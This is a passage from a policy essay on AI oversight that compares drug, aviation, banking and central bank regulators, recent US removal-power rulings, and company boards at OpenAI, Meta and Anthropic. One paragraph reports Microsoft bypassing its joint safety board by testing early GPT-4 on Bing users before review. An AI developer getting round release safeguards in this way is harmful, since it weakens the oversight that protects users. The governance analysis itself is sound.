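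Prasad left on 29 July. Two people familiar with the matter said he was ousted, according to a Washington Post report carried by News India Times, *Top FDA vaccine regulator under Trump, Vinay Prasad, ousted amid conservative criticism*. The health secretary and the FDA commissioner had both defended him, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Top FDA official resigns*, so the pressure that removed him probably came through the White House.

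The FDA's reason for changing its request is less clear. The reversal came during the political campaign, and the agency said it would keep listening to patients. But the three people who died could not walk, so the evidence had always supported a partial pause better than a complete one. The FDA may have both corrected an excessive request and yielded to pressure. It kept the narrower restriction, and in November 2025 it limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its most serious type of warning. Prasad returned two weeks after his resignation and left again in April 2026 after further disputes with drug companies.

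### Trust in the FDA since 2024

Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that the public trusted the FDA less than it once had, and recent polls show a much faster decline. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) measured confidence in the FDA as a source of public health information, and Medical Economics (2026) gives the earlier range for the FDA and two other federal health agencies. The de Beaumont Foundation (2026) worked with Harvard researchers on a poll about trust, and KFF, a health policy organisation, asked about independence.

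| Poll | What it measured | Earlier result | 2026 result for the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Confidence that it provides trustworthy information | 72–74% across three agencies, September 2024 | 59%, August |
| de Beaumont Foundation | Trust in the agency | Not given | 53%, March–April |
| KFF | Confidence that it acts without outside interference | Not given | 36%, April |

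Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust in the FDA is collapsing* that the public has lost more faith in the agency's independence than in its competence. The KFF result fits this view, but a single poll cannot show what caused the decline. In the de Beaumont poll, 60 per cent agreed that federal health agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes, so procedure may matter too.

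Events at the FDA gave people reasons to doubt it. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned on 12 May 2026. President Trump had rebuked him for moving too slowly on flavoured vapes, and the FDA approved them days later, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump says FDA Commissioner Makary is out*. A source familiar with Makary's thinking said he resigned because he did not want to approve something he did not believe in. In November, the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him after support wavered among Republican senators, KSBY reported. On 1 December, Russo (2026) reported in *MAHA-backed Sara Brenner tapped to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* that another temporary head had been chosen.

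Drug companies still apply for approval because the law, insurers and doctors require it. Falling trust is more likely to show in how companies and activists contest decisions. If they think the White House can change a decision, they have less reason to persuade the FDA's scientists. Senator Ron Johnson, who is investigating the FDA's rejections of drugs for rare diseases, told Axios that the commissioner needed to overrule his career researchers (*The cloud over the FDA has not yet lifted*, 2026).

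### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also defer to one another. The manufacturer's home country certifies a new aircraft, and other countries usually accept the certificate after limited checks. This gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) influence far beyond its legal powers. But the FAA had too few engineers to do all the certification work itself, so it relied on Boeing employees to do much of it.

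The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which Boeing had made more powerful during development. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need.

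After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after a second crash, in Ethiopia. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA said that evening that it had no basis for doing the same. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing new evidence that the two crashes were similar.

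The FAA's own estimate had given it a reason to act months earlier, though it could argue that it was waiting for data while others acted on fear. It could also argue that foreign governments had less to lose, since Boeing was not their manufacturer. China was also in a trade dispute with the United States.

The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, but the European regulator carried out its own review and approved the aircraft two months later, with some conditions of its own. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. Boeing had benefited from the FAA's reputation, and its own conduct helped damage that reputation, which slowed the company's access to foreign markets.

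Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who certify aircraft on the agency's behalf. In 2019, FAA inspectors also took over issuing the final certificate for each new 737 MAX, and Boeing did not regain part of that work until September 2025. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and then limited Boeing's production.

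### Bank supervision and Credit Suisse

Bank supervisors have closer contact with companies than the FDA or the FAA. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervision began by agreement among banks and that statutes later made it binding. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has long placed teams of examiners inside the largest banks, where they read internal documents and question managers throughout the year. Banks fund the agency through a levy, so it does not depend on Congress for an annual budget. Swiss financial firms fund their supervisor, FINMA, in a similar way.

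Bank supervisors usually begin with a confidential letter that lists problems and deadlines. Before they withdraw a licence, they can also remove managers and, where the law allows, impose fines. Confidentiality lets a bank correct a fault without frightening its depositors, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing when a bank ignores a supervisor for years.

Permanent contact with a bank can make examiners too sympathetic to it. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim, found that its supervisors often deferred to bankers and hesitated to speak up. AI developers may soon have outside evaluators in a similar position. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent access of the kind employees have.

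Credit Suisse collapsed despite active supervision by FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. Between 2012 and the bank's rescue in 2023, FINMA opened 43 preliminary investigations, issued nine reprimands, filed 16 criminal charges and brought 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank, according to Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse*. FINMA also carried out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that required action. The bank's managers repeatedly resisted FINMA's instructions and asked for lighter requirements, according to The Swiss Times' *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management* (2023).

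In March 2023 customers withdrew money from Credit Suisse so quickly that it faced immediate insolvency, and the Swiss government arranged its sale to its rival UBS over a weekend. Only months earlier, Credit Suisse had received full marks for its resolution planning, the preparations for winding down a bank in an orderly way, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

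FINMA says it went to the limits of its legal powers, according to Swissinfo, and it has asked for the power to impose fines. In the title of a legal commentary, CDBF calls this defence *FINMA's admission of helplessness*. FINMA had an interest in blaming the law for its own failure. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry in December 2024 put most of the blame on Credit Suisse's managers but criticised FINMA for granting the bank relief from capital rules in 2017.

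FINMA's strongest power, withdrawing the bank's licence, was too destructive to use because the bank was so large that losing its licence would have set off the panic the power was meant to prevent. The bank's managers knew this, so the threat did little to deter them.

Fines alone might not have changed the outcome. American supervisors could fine banks, but Silicon Valley Bank failed in the same month with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had been too slow to escalate.

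### Conditions that recur

In these cases, regulators had the most influence when the company needed something from them soon. Richardson-Merrell could not sell thalidomide while Kelsey's questions remained open, and Sarepta needed new safety wording and permission to restart its trials. Credit Suisse already had its licence and had little reason to fear losing it. For AI, this favours a review before release over a power to recall a model that millions of people already use.

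Regulators also needed their own knowledge of the product. The FAA depended on Boeing for facts about MCAS and misjudged the danger, while Kelsey could see for herself that the evidence was incomplete. Regulators then needed a penalty they could realistically impose, which FINMA lacked despite its hundreds of findings. An AI body with no measures between a fine and a shutdown might have the same problem.

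Independence from both industry and politicians mattered. The FAA was too close to the company it regulated, and the FDA became exposed to pressure from the White House. Funding a regulator through a levy on companies can protect it from politicians who would otherwise control its budget, but it does not stop a president from dismissing its leaders.

### Forgotten failures

These conditions could seem important only because of which agencies researchers choose to study. Researchers write about the FDA because it became powerful, and they write fewer books about agencies that failed early. If the failed agencies met the same conditions, those conditions would not explain success.

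The US Office of Thrift Supervision had experienced examiners, income from a levy and the power to close the savings banks it supervised. But lenders could switch supervisors by changing their type of licence, and the office lost income when a large one left. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the office in 2007. Washington Mutual, which the office also supervised, became the largest bank failure in American history in 2008, and Congress abolished the office two years later. A levy therefore protects a regulator only if companies cannot take their fees elsewhere. National AI regulators would face similar competition if developers could easily move to another country.

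Japan's nuclear regulator had technical staff and control over licences, but it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The government replaced it after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Its failure is evidence that independence matters, although an earthquake and tsunami of that size would have tested any regulator.

Comparing the same agency at different times avoids some of this bias but does not separate reputation from law, because an agency's legal powers often change when its reputation does. Congress strengthened the FDA just as thalidomide made it famous, so companies may have obeyed the new law without thinking more highly of the agency. The foreign response to the 737 MAX is better evidence for Carpenter's theory. The agreements under which regulators accept each other's certificates stayed largely the same after the crashes, but European officials checked Boeing's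 work much more closely because they no longer trusted the FAA to have done so.

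## When an unelected body overrules voters

A regulator can earn deference through competence, as the FDA did, and still have no right to overrule the public. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel called this problem the "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). He was writing about the US Supreme Court, where judges whom voters cannot remove can strike down laws passed by the people's current representatives. His objection concerns normative legitimacy, so it can apply to a court even when almost everyone obeys its rulings.

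The objection is stronger against an expert agency than against a court. A judge can reply that she enforces a constitution, which an earlier and usually larger majority adopted. The head of an agency can point only to a statute, often a vague one, and the agency may write the rules, investigate breaches and judge the cases. Technical knowledge also cannot settle the main question, which is whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Experts might agree that a model will speed up medical research and that it has a one in a thousand chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster, but their opinion on whether the research is worth that risk arguably counts no more than anyone else's.

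Justice Neil Gorsuch makes a similar point in his concurrence in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss regulators. He writes that even experts almost always have to trade one value against another when they make policy. He traces the idea of insulating experts from politics to scholars such as Woodrow Wilson, who called the people "selfish, ignorant, timid, stubborn, or foolish".

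The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 2006 that judges who disagree about rights settle the matter by voting among themselves, so judicial review replaces a vote of many with a vote of a few. An AI commission that split three to two over a model would do the same. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1957 that the problem is smaller in practice, because presidents appoint new justices and the Supreme Court seldom resists a lasting majority for long. His argument is less reassuring for AI, where a year's delay may outlast a model's commercial life.

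### A blocked product and a refused halt

If 70 per cent of voters want a free AI medical assistant and the oversight body blocks it because testers got it to design a dangerous virus, the majority loses something it values. But the virus could harm anyone, including children and foreigners who have no vote, so the body can argue that it is protecting people whom the majority has no right to endanger. This defence would be much weaker if the only risk were bad medical advice to adults who had chosen to use the product.

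Suppose 70 per cent of voters want all developers to stop training more powerful models. The body declines because its statute allows a stop order only against a model it can show is dangerous. It has issued no order, so the decision stays with company executives, who are also unelected. If the body halted the whole industry without legal authority, it would overrule the legislature that limited its powers, so the proper remedy is a new law. In the United States, such a law may be impossible to pass, because the president can veto it and Congress then needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto.

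The oversight body can lift a mistaken block, although patients may suffer in the meantime, but if it wrongly refuses a halt, the damage may be permanent. This is a reason to give the legislature a fast way to order a halt itself. It is hardly a reason to make the body follow opinion polls, since people may answer a pollster before they have considered what they would lose from a halt.

### Delegation by a legislature

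The most common reply to Bickel is that voters control the agency indirectly, by electing the legislature that creates it, sets its aims and can change or abolish it. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone developed this defence for European regulators in the 1990s. He argued that politicians delegate mainly to make their promises credible, because investors and citizens doubt that a government will keep a policy after the next election. In his view, clear and narrow aims, a duty to give reasons, and judicial review can keep an agency accountable even when no politician directs it.

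Majone limited the argument to decisions that can leave society as a whole better off, such as correcting a market failure. He thought decisions that mainly take from one group and give to another need majority support, so elected politicians should make them. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix objected in 2006 that most regulation does some of both. Blocking an AI model, for example, protects the public but also takes revenue from its developer and sends customers to rivals. Under Majone's limit, an AI body could block a model that helps people make weapons, but it could not block one for putting translators out of work, since that is a dispute over who should bear the losses from progress.

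The defence also depends on whether the legislature can take the power back in practice. Gorsuch doubts that the US Congress can. Congress delegates power with an ordinary majority and the president's signature, but a president who has gained control of an agency would probably veto a bill to weaken it.

### Participation, results and procedure

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished two sources of democratic legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation, chiefly through elections, and output legitimacy comes from solving problems that citizens want solved. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from how competently, openly and accountably officials make decisions, and whom they consult.

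Schmidt argued that input and output can partly compensate for each other. People may accept a policy they had little say in if it works well, or a failed policy if they voted for it. She also argued that good procedure cannot make up for a lack of both, although corrupt or biased procedure damages both. An AI body therefore could not establish its legitimacy through careful hearings alone.

An AI oversight body would also have trouble proving its results and consulting the public. Its results would be hard to prove because a prevented disaster leaves little evidence. Public consultation may mostly attract companies. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 proposed US federal rules with the final versions, and found that agencies appeared to change rules to suit business but not other commenters. Businesses may have sent better arguments.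 Even so, an AI body that relied on written comments would probably hear far more from developers than from the people its decisions protect.

### Precommitment against temptation

A majority may also want an institution that can refuse it. The usual comparison is with Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Central banking supplies the most precise version of this argument, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out in 1977 and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed in 1983. In a simple form, a government tries to minimise this loss:

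Loss = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation in per cent and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed on their wages. Unexpected inflation briefly creates jobs, and b is the weight the government gives to them. Once wages are fixed, the government does best by choosing π = b. But workers and employers can work this out in advance, so they expect inflation of b and agree on higher wages. The country then gets inflation of b without any extra jobs, because the inflation was expected.

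If b is 4, inflation is 4 per cent and the loss is 8. If the government hands the decision to a central banker whose b is 1, inflation falls to 1 per cent and the loss falls to 0.5, while the number of jobs stays the same. Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing such a banker in 1985, but warned that one who cares too little about jobs will respond badly to unexpected shocks.

Governments may face a similar temptation over AI. A legislature can sincerely resolve to stop any model above some level of danger, then relent when a popular model reaches that level and a foreign rival is about to release its own. An independent body could hold it to the earlier decision. But in the monetary model, the government gains nothing from giving in because everyone anticipates it. Releasing a risky AI model can bring real benefits, so a legislature that changes its mind may be responding to good evidence. There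 is also no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, whereas inflation is a published number.

The philosopher Jon Elster, who in 1979 made Ulysses tied to the mast a famous model of self-restraint, later doubted that the comparison suits constitutions, because the people who write them often bind others instead of themselves. An AI law that did the same would let the voters of 2027 restrict the voters of 2040. That is easier to justify if the later voters can undo the restriction after a delay, for example through a second vote following an election.

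### Institutions that no single electorate controls

None of these replies works well for people outside the country whose legislature created the body. When one government has a model switched off worldwide, foreign users lose it without having voted for anyone involved. An international body would not be fully accountable to any of its many electorates.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a standard for such cases in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They considered a world democracy unrealistic and the consent of states insufficient, since many governments do not represent their citizens and weak states often have little choice. Their standard combines several conditions:

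- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not persistently violate basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative.
- It broadly follows its own stated aims and procedures.
- It publishes enough reliable information for outsiders to judge it, and lets them contest its aims as well as its results.

An international AI body could meet the first condition and fail the fourth if it claimed to block models for safety but mostly blocked those that competed with its richest members' companies. The information condition would be the hardest to meet. Publishing exactly how a model helps someone build a weapon would spread the danger, so the body might have to show its evidence only to vetted scientists from several countries. The standard leaves room for argument, particularly over what counts as a feasible alternative, but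 it does not require a global majority vote, which would be impossible to hold.

### Building and limiting independence

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has most of the usual protections. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". Congress does not control its budget, and representatives of privately owned regional banks help to set policy. One governor's term ends every two years, so a president fills only two seats in a four-year term unless a governor leaves early.

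Limits on an independent agency's power matter as much for the democratic argument. Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve's powers. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that any change to the protection of its governors "must come from Congress, not the courts", as quoted in Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026). Courts can review whether an independent agency has stayed within the law, and a published mandate lets everyone check the agency's decisions against a stated aim.

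Britain draws the line between politics and expertise more clearly. The elected government sets the inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to reach it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter. The Treasury can also take over for a limited time in an extreme economic emergency. An AI law could copy this division by having the legislature decide how much risk is acceptable while the oversight body judges whether a model exceeds it. Experts would then not have to decide whether medical research is worth a given chance of disaster. But legislators would have to quantify or at least describe that chance, and many would prefer that someone else take the blame.

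### Evidence from central banks

In a study of 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that those with more independent central banks had lower average inflation and no worse growth or unemployment. This matched the theory that independence lowers inflation, but the two might share a cause. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that both arise where a powerful financial industry dislikes inflation.

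Legal protection was also an unreliable guide to real independence. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in the industrial ones. In developing countries, how often central bank governors lost their jobs predicted inflation better. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) combined 59 studies and found that independence had an effect on inflation even after allowing for journals' preference for positive results. Independence probably helps, but less than the early comparisons suggested and mainly where politicians respect it.

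Turkey shows what can happen when politicians do not respect a central bank's independence. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who holds the unusual view that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. The bank then cut its main rate from 19 to 14 per cent in late 2021, and annual inflation rose from about 20 per cent to 85 per cent a year later. Rising energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine contributed, but few comparable countries had inflation nearly as high. Carola Binder (2021) examined reports on 118 central banks and found political pressure even on those with strong legal protection, nearly always for looser policy.

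In the United States, the Federal Reserve has so far resisted. President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud before she joined. She denies it and says he wants lower interest rates. The Supreme Court let her stay while her lawsuit continues, but it wrote in a footnote that nothing stopped the president from "trying again" if he gave her proper notice and a chance to reply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026).

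Trump tried again to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve. In October he appointed a three-member committee that includes his chief economic adviser, and it set a closed hearing for 14 December, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Committee to Hold Hearing on Possible Removal of Lisa D. Cook*. Cook refused to attend, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

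Cook has kept her post for more than a year, a real success for the legal protection, but the pressure may still have had an effect. The majority in her case observed that if any past misstep could become a pretext for dismissal, a governor would consider that risk when deciding how to vote.

### US law after *Slaughter* and *Cook*

The Supreme Court decided both cases on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, without giving a reason. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on to create independent agencies. In *Trump v. Cook*, it voted five to four to uphold the protection for Federal Reserve governors.

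The majority in *Slaughter* classed the commission's main powers as executive: writing binding rules, enforcing them through its own hearings, and suing companies in court. It reasoned that those who use executive power must answer to the president so that voters know whom to blame. This reasoning turns something close to Bickel's objection into a legal rule. Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised the objection against the majority itself in a dissent quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, complaining that six justices had decided that they alone should settle one of the oldest debates in American history.

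The majority in *Cook* upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal without cause by comparing the Fed with the national banks of 1791 and 1816, which early Congresses had deliberately placed beyond the president's control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), a briefing for legislators, suggests that any other agency seeking an exception might need a similar precedent from the founding era. AI regulation has no obvious one. Even the Fed's exception has uncertain limits, since the Fed also regulates banks, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the justices left open how much executive power its protected governors may use.

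A federal body that ordered developers to withdraw models would plainly use executive power. Applied to AI, the two rulings suggest the following:

| What the AI body does | Could Congress protect its leaders from dismissal at will? |
|---|---|
| Writes binding rules, issues stop orders or sues developers | Almost certainly not |
| Tests models and publishes the results, with no power to block | Possibly; the Supreme Court distinguished powers to investigate and inform |
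| Decides disputes as a specialised court, like the US Tax Court | Undecided |
| Acts under a state's law | *Slaughter* does not cover state officials; the state's constitution decides |

Congress may therefore be able to protect the people who test a model from removal by the president, but not the people who can block its deployment. If it tried to protect both, an agency designed to be independent could come under the president's control with all its powers intact, because when the Supreme Court finds such protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes down only that clause and leaves the rest of the law in force.

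Congress could also require Senate approval of nominees, a quorum (a minimum number of members who must be present), or a supermajority for important decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from outside that party. The briefing warns that such rules can stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

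A president could also exploit a rule that requires four of five votes by dismissing the two opposition members, leaving too few to act. That would keep new models off the market if each one needed a license, but let every release go ahead if the body could only issue stop orders. A Congress that feared a president too friendly to developers should therefore prefer licensing, while one that feared a president who punishes companies he dislikes should prefer stop orders that lapse unless a court confirms them.

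An agency head whom the president can dismiss can still have power. The FDA became powerful even though its head had no protection from dismissal, but a new AI agency would begin without the FDA's reputation.

### A standards board outside government

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, concludes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that an AI agency is the wrong goal. He points out that the leading proposals in Washington all end with an official the president can dismiss. Developers already have much of what regulation would require, he argues, including safety frameworks, published descriptions of each model's weaknesses and tests by outsiders. He gives the example of Microsoft, whose internal review has handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on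 police body cameras. But companies cannot supply an independent check that they followed their own procedures.

He would fill the gap with a written standard and a corps of auditors, modelled on accounting. Professional bodies founded an international accounting standards committee in 1973, and for decades it was, in his words, a club. The US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 the board separated from the industry that funded it. Its members now work full time, give up their ties to firms and draw salaries from a foundation they do not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions require its standards.

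Critics can reply that such a board has no democratic mandate. Neither voters nor the officials they elect can remove its members, whereas an agency under the White House at least answers to an elected president. The board would also decide questions of value, such as how much danger is tolerable, and present its answers as technical standards.

The accounting model offers a partial answer, because its international standards bind companies only where a public authority adopts them. Each country can consent, refuse or later withdraw, which fits Buchanan and Keohane's first condition. But relying on a public authority also brings back political influence. American courts limit how far private bodies can exercise government power without supervision, so a public agency would probably have to approve any standard that could keep a model off the market. After *Slaughter*, the president could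 dismiss that agency's leaders.

Being private did not protect accounting boards from political pressure either. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the European Union threatened to write its own exception to a rule on how banks value certain assets. The international board relaxed the rule within days and skipped its usual public consultation. The following March, members of the US Congress threatened to legislate if the American board did not loosen a similar rule, and the board loosened it three weeks later.

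An accounting board also does not block anything. Auditors report whether a company followed the standard, and others impose the consequences, such as stock exchanges that exclude companies without audited accounts. An AI standards board would need equivalents, perhaps insurers that refuse to cover an unaudited model or large customers that refuse to buy one. Accountants could build on centuries of bookkeeping practice when they wrote their standards, whereas AI researchers still disagree about what a safety test proves.

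## Oversight boards created by companies

A company can create its own oversight board, choose the first members and pay for it. Such a board can start work before a legislature has agreed on any rules, and it can see documents that few regulators ever see. The risk is that the company ignores or abolishes it once a decision becomes expensive. In 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, who had no legal power to overrule it, but he returned to the job within five days.

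### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

In November 2023, a non-profit organisation controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Its six directors had a duty to the mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, and investors had no seats on the board. On 17 November, four of the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company hours later. Microsoft, which had committed about 13 billion dollars to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

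On Sunday the directors appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By Monday evening more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

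The directors had clear legal authority. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him. It also found that they had not warned the main stakeholders, completed a full inquiry or let Altman respond. By Tom Tyler's criteria this was poor procedure, since Altman had no voice and the board gave the staff no reasons they could evaluate. Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave a fuller explanation in May 2024, long after the employees had sided with Altman. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes.

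Better procedure might not have saved the board. Employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. They could also confidently threaten to leave, because Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. Loyalty to Altman, money and the directors' silence all gave employees reasons to sign the letter, so the letter is not evidence of how much each mattered.

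OpenAI's board was not trying to block a model when it dismissed Sam Altman, and WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not stem from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees might resist less if a board stopped one model and showed them the test results, but a long delay would threaten the value of their shares, as the dismissal did.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety board to approve important releases. In late 2022, Microsoft circumvented the board by testing an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed the tests. Outsiders learned of this only because Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied his account, then confirmed it and said that the board had approved the tests later.

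### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the most developed oversight body created by a company. Meta set it up after years of scandal over what it allowed on Facebook. The company published the board's charter in 2019 and put $130 million into a trust, then added $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the board's members and staff. Trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for a decision that Meta dislikes.

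Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can ask the Oversight Board to hear their case, and Meta can refer cases too. When the Board orders Meta to restore or remove a post, Meta has to comply within seven days unless that would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must answer these recommendations in public, but it may reject them.

A 2023 case from Cambodia showed the difference between the Board's orders and its recommendations. The prime minister, Hun Sen, had threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend his accounts.

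Members of the Oversight Board think its record should impress other technology companies. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, about 75 per cent of which Meta adopted in whole or in part. The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that Meta has kept its promise to carry out the case decisions. They credit the Board with a protocol for crises such as wars and riots, and with notices that tell users which rule they broke.

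These authors all belong to the Oversight Board, and the 75 per cent is the board's own count. The figure counts trivial and major changes equally and includes recommendations that Meta adopted only in part. A board can also raise its score by recommending what the company is already willing to do, just as a court can improve its compliance rate by avoiding orders that a government would defy.

Meta's compliance in individual cases is easier to verify, but it costs the company very little. Restoring a photograph about breast cancer does not reduce revenue, so the risk of even a small loss of reputation is enough to make Meta comply. The Board's record does not show how a company would respond to an order to stop selling a frontier model.

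The best-known case before Facebook's Oversight Board was the company's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected that no published rule allowed an indefinite one, and it gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook complied by setting a two-year suspension, but the Board had left the hardest part of the decision to the company.

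Critics object to how little the Board controls. By the end of 2021 it had received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases. It also depends on Meta for information. In 2021 the Board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a programme that gave some prominent users' posts extra review before removal. According to Aswad and colleagues, this meant that posts breaking the rules stayed up for days while they were spreading fastest. It took leaked documents in the press to reveal how far cross-check extended. The Board later made more than 32 recommendations about the programme.

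In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States, relax its rules on hateful conduct and focus automated enforcement on the most serious violations. These were policy changes, so he did not need the Oversight Board's consent. In April the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and for publishing nothing about any prior study of the effects on human rights. Meta kept the main changes, which it could do without defying the Board because it had never promised to obey the Board on policy. The Board therefore had no binding power over the most important content decision in years.

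The Board still decides cases, and in March 2026 it warned that a worldwide expansion of Community Notes, the user-written replacement for fact-checks, carried human rights risks. Nossel, a Board member, concedes in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the Board's powers are "sharply limited" and that it is not a court. She responds that people who call it toothless are really arguing for stronger oversight. That is a fair reply to anyone who would abolish the Board, but it does not address the objection that a weak board can help a company resist stronger regulation.

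### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The company formed the committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. In September 2024 it removed him, made the computer scientist Zico Kolter chair and announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it committed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee would stay under the non-profit foundation that controls the company. Under the same commitments, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

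Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. No such intervention is publicly known. The committee may have delayed models in private, or engineers may have fixed problems because they expected an objection. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is effective or idle because its proceedings are confidential.

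Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no direct power over releases. The company wrote in its 2023 description of the trust that trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic would elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Yoshino and Lemos report that directors chosen by the trust now hold that majority. To stop a release they thought too dangerous, trustees would have to persuade or replace these directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This could change the company's direction over some months, but it is a slow way to stop a launch that is only days away.

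Yoshino and Lemos call Anthropic's trust innovative but complain that its governing agreement is secret, that trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders can override it under conditions few people understand. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and said that the required majority rises as the trust gains power. It presented the clause as a safeguard because the design was experimental. The critic Zach Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that, without knowing the exact thresholds, outsiders could not rule out that the trust was powerless. Nobody has publicly reported the trust stopping a release.

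### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

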